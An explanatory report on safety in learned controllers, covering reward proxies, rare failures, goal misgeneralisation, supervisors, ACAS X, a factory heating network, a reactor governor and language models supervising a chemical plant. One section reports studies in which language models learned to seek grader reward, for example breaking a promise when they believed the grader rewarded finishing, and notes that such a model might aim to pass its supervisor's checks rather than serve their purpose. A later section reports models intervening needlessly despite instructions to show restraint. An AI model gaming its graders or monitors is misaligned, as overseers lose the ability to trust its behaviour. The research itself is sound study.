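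When margins are predicted, a policy also tends to choose actions whose risk the prediction underestimates. Suppose ten heating plans each have a true failure risk of 5%, and the predictions are wrong by up to 3 percentage points in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The lowest predicted risk will then average about 2.5%, half the true risk. The gap grows with the number of plans.

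Sometimes a reward uses success at each step of a task as a stand-in for safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, warns that a robot can appear competent at every step while hidden risk builds up. An early planning error may do no harm until the robot handles a particular object much later. A reward for each completed step would not penalize the error.

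### Failures too rare to learn from

Suppose a failure occurs on one day in a million, and each training episode simulates one day. The number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is:

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 3\ \text{million}$$

Running 3 million episodes would take more than 8,000 years on a real tank and 50 minutes on a simulator that runs 1,000 episodes a second. If the controller fails about once in a million episodes, estimating the failure rate to within about 10% requires roughly 100 failures, or 100 million episodes, which would take the same simulator 28 hours.

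The problem also affects much less reliable systems. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a policy that controls a Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, roughly one run in 2,800 fails, so observing a hundred failures would take about 280,000 runs. A test of 50 runs would have less than a 2% chance of including a failure.

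A training run that is too short can make a risky plan look safe, as with the tank's rare 24-hour outages, but it can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose an explosion that costs €10 million has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each day, for an expected loss of €10 a day. A run of 100,000 days has a 90% chance of containing no explosion, but if one occurs, the estimated loss is €100 a day, ten times too high.

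A larger penalty doesn't solve this. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a limit for policy-gradient methods, which use sampled episodes to estimate how to change the policy's network. The paper is about language models, but the mathematics also applies to controllers. Let *Z* be one episode's contribution to a change in some direction, and suppose the reward is zero unless an event of probability *p* occurs. The ratio of signal to noise is then:

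$$\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}} = \sqrt{p}\;\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \text{event}]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2 \mid \text{event}]}} \le \sqrt{p}$$

For a one-in-a-million event, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most 0.001. Averaging over *N* episodes raises the ratio by a factor of √*N*, so at least a million episodes are needed for the signal to match the noise. Making the penalty ten times as large multiplies both the signal and the noise by ten, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

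Penalizing a shrinking safety margin gives the policy more feedback than penalizing only failures, because near misses are much more common. But the policy is then learning from a proxy again, and the margin may not reflect the real hazard.

Another remedy is *importance sampling*, which makes rare events more common in simulation and gives each one less weight to compensate. Suppose burner faults cause a failure once in a million days. If the simulator makes those faults 10,000 times as frequent, 10,000 day-long episodes will contain about 100 failures, and each counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Without that correction, the policy would guard too heavily against these faults.

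In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a language model's random choices produce a rare outcome. In the settings where they could best verify the results, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. A simulator for a physical controller can make a fault more frequent only if someone has included that fault in it.

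### Learning the wrong goal

Even with a correct reward and plenty of data, several goals may fit the training equally well. Suppose the tank's controller receives a timetable of hot-water draws, and in training the first draw is always at 6:00. A policy that heats the tank at 5:00 every day earns the same reward as one that heats it an hour before the first draw. If the first draw moves to 4:00, only the second policy heats the water in time.

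In *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Two research groups, led by Langosco and by Shah, introduced the term in 2022. In one early experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved when ordinary training allows a policy to pursue the wrong goal. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the intended and wrong goals conflict in a share α of training situations, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the wrong goal everywhere. It loses at most 1 in each conflicting situation, so its average loss is at most α, which is within ε.

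If α and ε are both 1%, for example, such a policy would count as nearly optimal. If conflicts make up 90% of situations after training and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each, its average loss rises above 0.45. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not how likely this is.

To see how common the problem is, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner. Unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, the mouse learned to go to the corner and ignore the cheese. About 10% was also needed in a task with keys and chests, but 1% was enough in a third task.

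To fix this, they train on the situations where the policy has the highest *regret*, the gap between its return and the best possible return. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so training concentrates on those mazes. They proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return for any mix of the available situations.

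In the maze, all the tested regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In the task with keys and chests, however, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible return poorly. The approach also requires a correct reward in the unusual situations and a way to create them. For a controller, that requires a simulator that stays accurate well outside normal operation.

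In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents on one goal and then another, where each goal was to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes. They then let each agent choose between two objects in 276 new combinations. The choices were mostly consistent. A score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the others.

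Agents usually followed an object's shape more than its colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new goal's other feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change what an agent pursued. Brown and Young predicted many of these preferences from the training history with a simple model.

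If controllers behave similarly, training for performance first and adding safety later may produce a different policy from training in the reverse order. The mazes are much simpler than a power plant or an aircraft, so the maze results are a reason to test both orders but don't establish which is better.

### When the plant changes

A policy that learned the right goal can still fail if the system changes. Suppose limescale builds up, so that the burner at full power heats the tank by 5 °C an hour instead of 6. The tank now has to be at 55 °C at 6:00 to get through the morning draw. A policy that learned to stop at 53 °C lets the water fall to 43 °C by 8:00.

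*Domain randomisation* prepares a policy for such changes by varying the simulator during training, for example by giving the burner a different strength in each episode. But training still maximises average reward, so, as with burner faults, the policy will learn to allow for a very weak burner only if that burner appears often enough in training to justify the extra heat.

A robust objective avoids this by optimising for the worst burner in a chosen range. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe an adversarial version, where a second learner picks the conditions in which the policy performs worst. Training is difficult because the two learners need to be well matched. None of these methods protects against a change outside the range the designer chose.

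### Evidence from language models

Two studies from 2026 examine what reward training teaches language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues asked whether models learn to do what their developers want or what they think will earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. In training, both usually lead to the same behaviour, so a high reward doesn't show which one a model has learned.

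The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of synthetic documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which the reverse is true. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

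| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Averaged over 14 coding tests of neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, models also followed the grader's preference more often as training continued, though the trend varied between tests. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

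The effect does not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and did not find the effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* gave a similar result, provided that reasoning about reward improves average performance and transfers between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills.

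This complicates the case for varied training, which is also the usual defence against a changing plant. But the concern applies mainly to models that can represent a grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking (earning reward through unintended actions) from *reward-seeking* (reasoning about what earns reward and acting on it). The racing boat is an example of reward hacking without reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward.

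The tank's controller sees only temperatures, times and prices, so it cannot reason about how its designers score it either. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often such a controller would misbehave. But for the tank too, good behaviour during training cannot show which goal a policy has learned when several would produce the same behaviour. Robots that run on language models are a closer comparison, because those models may already have a concept of being graded. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor used after training as a grader, so a reward-seeking robot might try to pass its supervisor's checks rather than serve their purpose.

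### Which failures a supervisor catches

A supervisor does not need to experience a failure to prevent it. A rule that fires the burner at 53 °C works the first time the tank cools to that temperature, even if this never happened in training. But it can respond only to what it measures and what its model covers:

| Failure | A supervisor catches it if | It misses it if |
|---|---|---|
| The reward uses only the top sensor | It has a limit and a sensor for the lower part of the tank | It reads only the top sensor |
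| Training never included a rare event | The event brings a measured temperature near its limit and the fallback still works | The event disables the burner, which the fallback needs |
| The policy heats by the clock, not the timetable | Its model includes the timetable | Its model assumes the first draw is at 6:00 |
| Limescale weakens the burner | It allows for a weak burner or measures the burner's actual strength | Its model still assumes 6 °C an hour |
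| A sensor sticks at 55 °C | An independent sensor shows a different temperature | The policy and the supervisor share the faulty sensor |

A fault that affects both the policy and the supervisor can remove most of the benefit of having a supervisor. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action on one day in 1,000, and the supervisor misses one such action in 1,000. If the two errors are independent, an accident happens about once in a million days. But if both rely on a sensor that fails dangerously once in 10,000 days, accidents become about a hundred times as common.

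Feng and colleagues describe how false signals can make a robot's or vehicle's laser scanner misreport obstacles, or make its satellite receiver give the wrong position. Higher-level checks may not detect these errors. A chance reflection can cause the same kind of scanner error as a deliberate attack.

A hazard missing from the specification is harder to address with extra sensors, because nobody knows what to measure. If the tank's supervisor checks only the temperature, it will not react when the burner gives off carbon monoxide. Training with the supervisor in place doesn't help either, because a policy that saves fuel by heating only the top of the tank can keep doing so as long as the supervisor permits it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez think that every real application must give people a way to intervene, but that this is not enough to make an agent safe.

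### The case for learned safety

Researchers who favour learned safety can point out that a supervisor is safer when it has to intervene less often. In the spacecraft docking task, a penalty for overrides reduced them from 242 to 1 per run with one type of supervisor. If every override is needed to prevent an accident and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, an accident would occur in about 21% of runs with 242 overrides, compared with 0.1% of runs with one.

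A learned policy can also respond to hazards that nobody described in a rule. In *Arrive and Survive* (2026), simulated robots learned to reach goals when their only safety signal was whether a run had ended in failure. The underlying method, which learns which future states tend to follow an action, had overestimated the value of dangerous actions because it did not account for the time lost when a failure ended a run early. After the researchers corrected for this, the robots survived more often and reached more goals. They could learn to avoid several causes of failure without being given a list of them.

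Someone has to define which outcomes count as failures, and those failures must happen often enough in training for the policy to learn to avoid them. Learning safety from a reward therefore suits a simulated robot, which can fall thousands of times, better than an industrial plant whose worst accident has never happened. A policy may react sensibly to an unlisted hazard that resembles one it has seen, but this isn't guaranteed.

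Kim and colleagues surveyed work on robot manipulation up to April 2026 and found limited evidence for safety built into policies. Run-time shields had more rigorous support, but only where the robot's movements matched the model. Formal support for both approaches was weak in tasks where a robot touches and moves objects over many steps.

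## Aircraft, heating and reactor control in practice

Large airliners carry a supervisor that guards against mid-air collisions, and the newest version's decisions come from an optimisation. Researchers have also combined optimised controllers or language models with outside safeguards in a factory heating network, a nuclear reactor and a chemical plant, though only the heating network was real hardware.

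| System | What the main controller pursues | What stands outside it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner with ACAS X | The crew and air traffic control fly the planned route | A table of costs that balances collision risk against needless alerts | Simulation, flight tests and airline service |
| Factory heating network | Low energy costs, with penalties for temperature deviations and frequent switching | A rule-based controller that takes over outside the temperature limits | 90 simulated days and 3 days on the plant |
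| Salt-cooled reactor | Meeting power demand at a low maintenance cost | A filter that changes power targets to respect flow and temperature limits | Simulation |
| Chemical plant | A language model adjusts the targets of ordinary regulators | A check on each action, and an interlock that shuts the plant down | Simulation |

### TCAS: rules written by hand

Three layers protect airliners from mid-air collisions. Route design keeps most of them apart, for example by giving eastbound and westbound flights different altitudes. Air traffic control resolves most of the remaining conflicts. If both fail, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners have used since the 1990s, warns the crew, usually in the last minute before a possible collision. Its *resolution advisories*, such as an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or faster, take priority over instructions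 from the ground.

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the core of its logic in three steps:

1. Extend both flight paths in a straight line. Continue only if the aircraft would soon pass too close to each other.
2. Simulate a climb and a descent, each starting after five seconds to allow for the pilot's reaction. Choose the direction that leaves more vertical distance.
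3. Simulate the advisories available in that direction. Issue the weakest one that achieves the required separation.

In one example, the required separation is 400 feet. Telling the crew to stop climbing would not achieve it, but a descent at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS advises that rate instead of 2,500 feet per minute.

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its advisories. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed air traffic control instead of TCAS. As airspace became busier, TCAS also gave many needless alerts. Dozens of further rules and thresholds surround the three steps, and engineers find it hard to predict how changing one will affect collision risk and alerts. The Federal Aviation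 Administration (FAA), the US regulator, therefore supported the development of a successor, ACAS X.

### ACAS X: a table of expected costs

ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners, issues the same kinds of advisory as TCAS but selects them from a table. For each situation, the table lists the expected penalty for every advisory and for issuing none, and ACAS Xa picks the option with the lowest penalty.

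The designers treated collision avoidance as a Markov decision process. Its state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay. There is a large penalty for a collision and a small one for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

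A computer fills in the table backwards, starting from the moment when the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The cost of action *a* in state *s* is its immediate cost *c* plus the average cost of the states that may follow, assuming the best choice in each of them:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose a collision costs 10,000 and an advisory costs 10. One step before the aircraft meet, the intruder is slightly below:

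| Action | Chance of a collision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 5% | 500 |
| Climb | 0.1% | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Descend | 30% | 3,000 + 10 = 3,010 |

The best action is to climb, with a penalty of 20. One step earlier, staying silent has a 40% chance of leading to this state and a 60% chance of leading to a harmless one, so its expected penalty is 8. Climbing immediately would incur a penalty of 10 even if it removed all danger, so the optimal policy waits. If the penalty for an advisory were only 5, waiting would have an expected penalty of 0.4 × 15 = 6, and climbing immediately would have a lower one. Reducing the penalty for an alert therefore makes the system warn the crew earlier.

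A simplified version described by Katz and colleagues issues no alert in two situations where one might be expected. When a distant intruder is at nearly the same altitude, the optimal policy waits until it is clearer whether the intruder will pass above or below. When a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending can prevent it, the aircraft is outside the viability kernel, and an advisory would add a penalty without reducing the risk. Withholding the alert in this second case is harmless only if the model is right that no manoeuvre would help.

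In flight, sensors cannot measure the state exactly, so ACAS X averages the costs over the states that fit the measurements. Suppose climbing costs 500 if the intruder is above and 20 if it is below, while descending costs 20 if the intruder is above and 500 if it is below. If there is a 70% chance that the intruder is above, the average cost is 356 for climbing and 164 for descending.

Some hand-written requirements remain as penalties that the system adds in flight. One discourages descents close to the ground. Another coordinates two aircraft that both carry a collision-avoidance system. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its advisory first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". The other aircraft then adds a large penalty to every advisory that conflicts with the message.

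### Tuning and testing the table

As in a reward for a heating controller, the weights set how much of one goal to give up for another. Tuning ACAS X took 15 months, during which developers repeatedly simulated encounters, measured collision risk and alerts, and adjusted the logic. The encounters came from a statistical model based on nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. The result had to satisfy regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations, who did not necessarily want the same balance between safety and alerts.

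The main safety measure was the probability of a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In simulated encounters, ACAS Xa lowered this probability by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS, and issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories. However, TCAS does slightly better when both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system and fly between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. ACAS Xa also issues an advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. In the encounters without an advisory, the aircraft converge very slowly, and the missing advisories did not reduce safety in simulations.

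Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning to train a search algorithm to find failures of ACAS X prototypes. The algorithm chose the random disturbances in a simulator and looked for the most probable sequence that ended in a near mid-air collision. Probability matters because almost any system fails if another aircraft behaves strangely enough. The researchers also searched for encounters that ended badly with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and reported their findings to the developers.

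After simulation, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and used the data to correct both the logic and the simulator. Nine months of airline-style operations across the United States then showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft still needed changes.

Even a well-tuned optimisation cannot make up for a controller's lack of necessary manoeuvres. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) used the same method to build a collision avoidance system that could only speed an aircraft up or slow it down. International standards allow such systems to leave at most 18% of the original collision risk when the other aircraft has no system, and 4% when it has one. The speed-only system missed both targets. In a head-on encounter, slowing down only delays the collision.

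### Replacing the table with a neural network

The table grows quickly with the number of state variables. ACAS Xu, the version for larger uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. A combined table would take terabytes, so the system's designers use separate tables for horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. A neural network could handle both types of manoeuvre together.

Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, trained such a network by reinforcement learning and tuned its reward weights automatically. They compared it with ACAS Xu on 50,000 simulated encounters, half of which would have been near mid-air collisions without any avoidance:

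| Controller | Near mid-air collisions | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, original weights | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Network, tuned weights | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu tables | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

The original weights penalized each step with an alert as heavily as a 1% chance of a near mid-air collision. Tuning lowered this to 0.07%, so the network alerted more readily. Tuning also raised the penalty for reversing an advisory from the equivalent of a 5% chance to 8.7%. Near mid-air collisions fell by 61% but were still about two and a half times as common as with the tables.

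Training was also unreliable. With one set of weights, three networks that differed only in their random starting values and training samples issued alerts in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. Dynamic programming on a fixed model produces the same table every time. With the weights that Cone and colleagues finally chose, the alert rate varied less, from 19% to 27%.

Many of the networks alerted in every encounter. Cone and colleagues suspect that the training data made the networks too cautious, because about 40% of training encounters would have ended in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft had taken no action. Making a danger more frequent in training has the same effect as raising its penalty, as with the burner faults in the hot-water tank.

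### What a proof can cover

Simulations check only some of the cases in the table. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) put the number of cases in the main table at half a trillion or more, too many to verify directly. They instead calculated *safe regions*, meaning the positions and speeds from which following an advisory provably prevents a near mid-air collision. Engineers can then compare the table's advice with these regions.

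The proofs depend on how the pilots behave. For a first advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the standard assumption is that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. Under that assumption, an aircraft in level flight gains about 340 feet in 20 seconds. But if the intruder climbs at 1,000 feet per minute for the same 20 seconds, it rises about 330 feet, and the manoeuvre adds almost no vertical separation.

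Earlier proofs assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also manoeuvre, within limits on its acceleration. They proved that the other aircraft can always avoid it if the encounter starts in a safe region. No such proof is possible if the intruder is much more agile.

The theorem does not prove that every entry in the table is safe. Advice outside a safe region may still work, but the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't cover a crew that ignores its advisory, as happened at Überlingen.

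### Certifying the result of an optimisation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, accepted ACAS Xa in 2022. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* allowed it alongside TCAS. A regulation that the European Union (2025) published that February requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers to have either the latest TCAS logic or ACAS Xa. In the United States, the FAA stopped accepting new applications for TCAS equipment designs in March 2022. Airlines are now replacing TCAS as they renew their avionics, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

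Approval for other aircraft is proceeding separately. Unmanned Airspace reported that new US standards for radar that can support ACAS Xu took effect in February 2026. ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, is still in development. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS worked as designed. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* cites the accident as a reason to extend protection to helicopters.

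ACAS X is a supervisor, since it stays outside the objectives of the crew and the airline and intervenes only when there is a risk of collision. Yet its designers produced it by minimising an expected cost that combines safety and convenience. They could certify it because the optimisation ends before take-off. The resulting table does not learn in flight, so engineers can test the exact version that will fly. Standards bodies publish the logic as computer code, manufacturers show that their equipment reproduces it, and regulators approve its installation on each type of aircraft. Changing the weights in the cost formula produces a new table, which needs new tests.

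The designers of ACAS X had a model of aircraft encounters and solved the decision problem by dynamic programming instead of trial and error. Its certification is therefore stronger evidence for optimised supervisors in general than for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

### A heating network in a research factory

In the heating network, the optimised part is the main controller and the rules are the supervisor. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a policy that ran a real network at the ETA Research Factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has a gas boiler, two gas-burning units that produce both heat and electricity, and a heat store that the controller can charge or discharge. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the heat producers and the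 consumers.

During production, the middle of the buffer must stay between 45 and 85 °C, the same range as for the hot-water tank in the earlier examples. The reward is a weighted sum that subtracts the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance, as well as penalties for temperature deviations, for switching units on and for running them too briefly. The researchers used the existing rule-based controller as a reference when they set the weights.

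Two safeguards do not depend on the reward. The policy cannot switch off a heat-and-power unit that has run for less than three hours. If the buffer's temperature leaves its allowed range, the plant's computer switches back to the rule-based controller until the temperature returns to that range. This fallback reacts only after a violation, which is acceptable when the result is lukewarm water but would be too late for a car or an aircraft.

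The researchers trained the policy in a simulator, then compared it with the rule-based controller in simulation and on the plant:

| Measure | Rules, 90 simulated days | Policy, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 days on the plant | Policy, 3 days on the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
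| Average runtime of heat-and-power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the policy cut costs by 18% and kept the temperature slightly closer to its target. On the plant, it cost 4% more than the rules and let the temperature fall three times as far below the target. It ran stably and produced slightly lower emissions.

Lademann and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the simulator. They had calibrated it with measurements from the plant, but over two days its energy totals were still off by 5% for gas and 6% for electricity. Several calibrated values also ended up at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that the simulator was missing something or that some measurements were wrong. A policy can learn to rely on details of a simulator that don't match the plant.

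In both settings, the policy also failed to take advantage of changing electricity prices. The heat store is meant to let the heat-and-power units run when electricity is expensive, so that the factory buys less of it, and to save the heat for later. The policy instead kept switching the store between charging and discharging, and never used the second unit. This made the temperature more stable.

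Lademann and colleagues suggest three causes. The policy received no forecasts of prices or demand, the reward weights may not have favoured long-term savings enough, and the discount factor gave too little weight to the future. The controller acted every three minutes, or 480 times a day. With γ = 0.99 per step, a euro saved a day later would count as less than one cent, compared with 62 cents with γ = 0.999. A discount factor that seems high enough for hourly decisions can therefore be much too low for a controller that acts more often.

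These causes apply equally in simulation, where the policy still beat the rules, so they explain the unused potential better than they explain the drop in performance on the plant.

Three days of plant testing include few price cycles and no full week of factory demand. The heat stores also started at different temperatures in the two runs, and a controller that starts with more stored heat needs less fuel. The researchers divided costs by the energy supplied to make the runs more comparable, but a difference of 0.3 ct/kWh is still too small to show that the policy costs more in general. The temperature result is clearer because the difference is much larger.

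The domestic water heater described earlier, which used a learned policy and a similar backup rule, did save money in the laboratory. It had a single heating element, and its controller learned from the heater's own operation, so simulator errors could not affect it in the same way. In the factory, the backup rule limited how far a poor policy could move the temperature, but it could not make the policy economical.

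### A reactor supervisor that tracks pump wear

Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, divide the work differently for a 280-megawatt reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. No such plant was available, so a detailed physics simulation stood in for it. The design has three levels:

- A policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the power target for each hour of the coming month and decides when to shut down for pump maintenance.
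- A *reference governor* checks each power target against operating limits and changes it if necessary.
- Conventional controllers move the control rods and adjust the pumps to reach the target.

The policy balances the grid's demand for power against wear and maintenance costs. Pumps wear faster when the power changes, so following demand exactly can be expensive. A new pump has a health score of 1, and the maintenance policy must keep the score above 0.2.

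The governor enforces minimum flow rates in two pumps and a maximum temperature of 890 K at the outlet of a heat exchanger. In its standard form, a reference governor moves the previous target *v* towards the requested target *r* by the largest fraction κ for which a model predicts no violation:

$$v_k = v_{k-1} + \kappa\,(r_k - v_{k-1}), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1$$

For example, if the reactor is running at 200 MW, the policy outputs a target of 280 MW, and the largest safe κ is 0.75, then the governor passes on a target of 260 MW.

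This division suits the two kinds of requirement. Wear builds up over months, and an operator may reasonably accept more of it in return for more electricity. A temperature limit applies at every moment, and extra revenue does not justify violating it.

Lim and colleagues simulated a year of operation. Both pumps were partly worn at the start, and the policy scheduled a shutdown after one month to service them. After the restart, the governor kept the reactor below some of the power levels the policy requested in March and April.

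In a separate test, the governor failed to prevent a violation. It predicts the plant's response with a fast approximate model, because the detailed simulation is too slow during operation. The approximate model slightly underestimated the outlet temperature while the power was changing, so the governor lowered the target too little, and the temperature exceeded 890 K in the detailed simulation. The researchers chose the limits to demonstrate the method, so the violation doesn't mean that a real reactor would have been in danger.

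One remedy is to correct the approximate model with measurements. When Lim and colleagues did this about every four minutes instead of hourly, the model predicted later power changes more accurately. But they measured only the reactor's power, and the governor's earlier failure involved a temperature.

Other researchers are testing language models as reactor controllers. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on simulated examples, without reinforcement learning, to choose control-rod movements for a single change in power. The share of its attempts that ended within 1% of the target power rose from 6% with 1,000 training examples to 92% with 100,000. They had not yet tested it with sensor faults or abnormal conditions, and they present it as one component of a layered defence, not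 as a safety system.

### A reasoning model above a chemical plant's regulators

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) gave language models a role that usually belongs to control-room operators. The test plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant that becomes unstable without control. Simple regulators control its valves, which the language model cannot move itself. When something goes wrong, the model can change the regulators' targets, switch on additional control loops or start a prepared procedure, such as cutting production by 25%.

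Two safeguards limit the model. A validator checks that each action is within bounds, then simulates the next six hours to see whether the action would make matters worse. Separately, an interlock stops the plant if reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa or a temperature or liquid level crosses its limit.

The model's instructions rank safety first, then equipment, continued operation, product quality and profit. No reward trained it for this plant. Each configuration faced 39 runs of 48 hours. In 15 of them, the simple regulators could cope without help, so any intervention was needless:

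| Configuration | Shutdowns by the interlock | Needless interventions | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regulators only | 15 of 39 | 0 of 15 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 of 39 | 0 of 15 | 1,123 |
| Scripted rules | 0 of 39 | 4 of 15 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 of 39 | 9 of 15 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 of 39 | 7 of 15 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 of 39 | 12 of 15 | 1,001 |
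| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 of 39 | 12 of 15 | 1,058 |

The language models prevented almost all the shutdowns that occurred with the simple regulators alone. But full conventional control, which engineers had designed for this plant, prevented all of them, never intervened needlessly and produced the most. The models were better at diagnosis. Sonnet-5 at high effort reached the correct final diagnosis in 26 of 39 runs, compared with 3 for the scripted rules.

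The models' performance also depended on the information they received. In one scenario, the plant had to switch to a different product grade. Sonnet-5 at first took no action, leaving the product 13.6 percentage points off target. Alhazmi then changed the model's status report to include the distance from the target, in the same format as the safety margins. The model switched on the right control loop, and the error fell to 0.2 points.

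All three shutdowns under language-model control happened because the liquid level in one vessel became too high or too low. In one, the plant would have recovered without help, but GLM-5.2 took five actions over about six hours, and the vessel drained seven hours after the last one. The validator had approved every action because each looked safe over the next six hours when simulated alone, but together they set off a slow oscillation. The hot-water tank's step-by-step check failed for a similar reason, because it covered only the next hour.

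The validator made no difference to the strongest configuration, Sonnet-5 at high effort, which still completed all 39 runs when Alhazmi switched the validator off. The test conditions were also favourable, because the validator had access to the plant's exact state and to future disturbances. In a real plant, it would have to estimate the state from noisy sensors and would have no access to future disturbances.

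Needless interventions were much more common than shutdowns. The language models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that required no action, despite instructions to show restraint. ACAS X includes a penalty for every alert in its calculation, but nothing enforced the language models' instructions, and the validator blocked only dangerous actions.

Alhazmi proposes blocking intervention whenever the simulation predicts that the plant will stay within its limits and on target without it. In a small trial with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, a cautious version of this rule reduced the share of time the system ran without handing over to a human operator from 100% to 41%.
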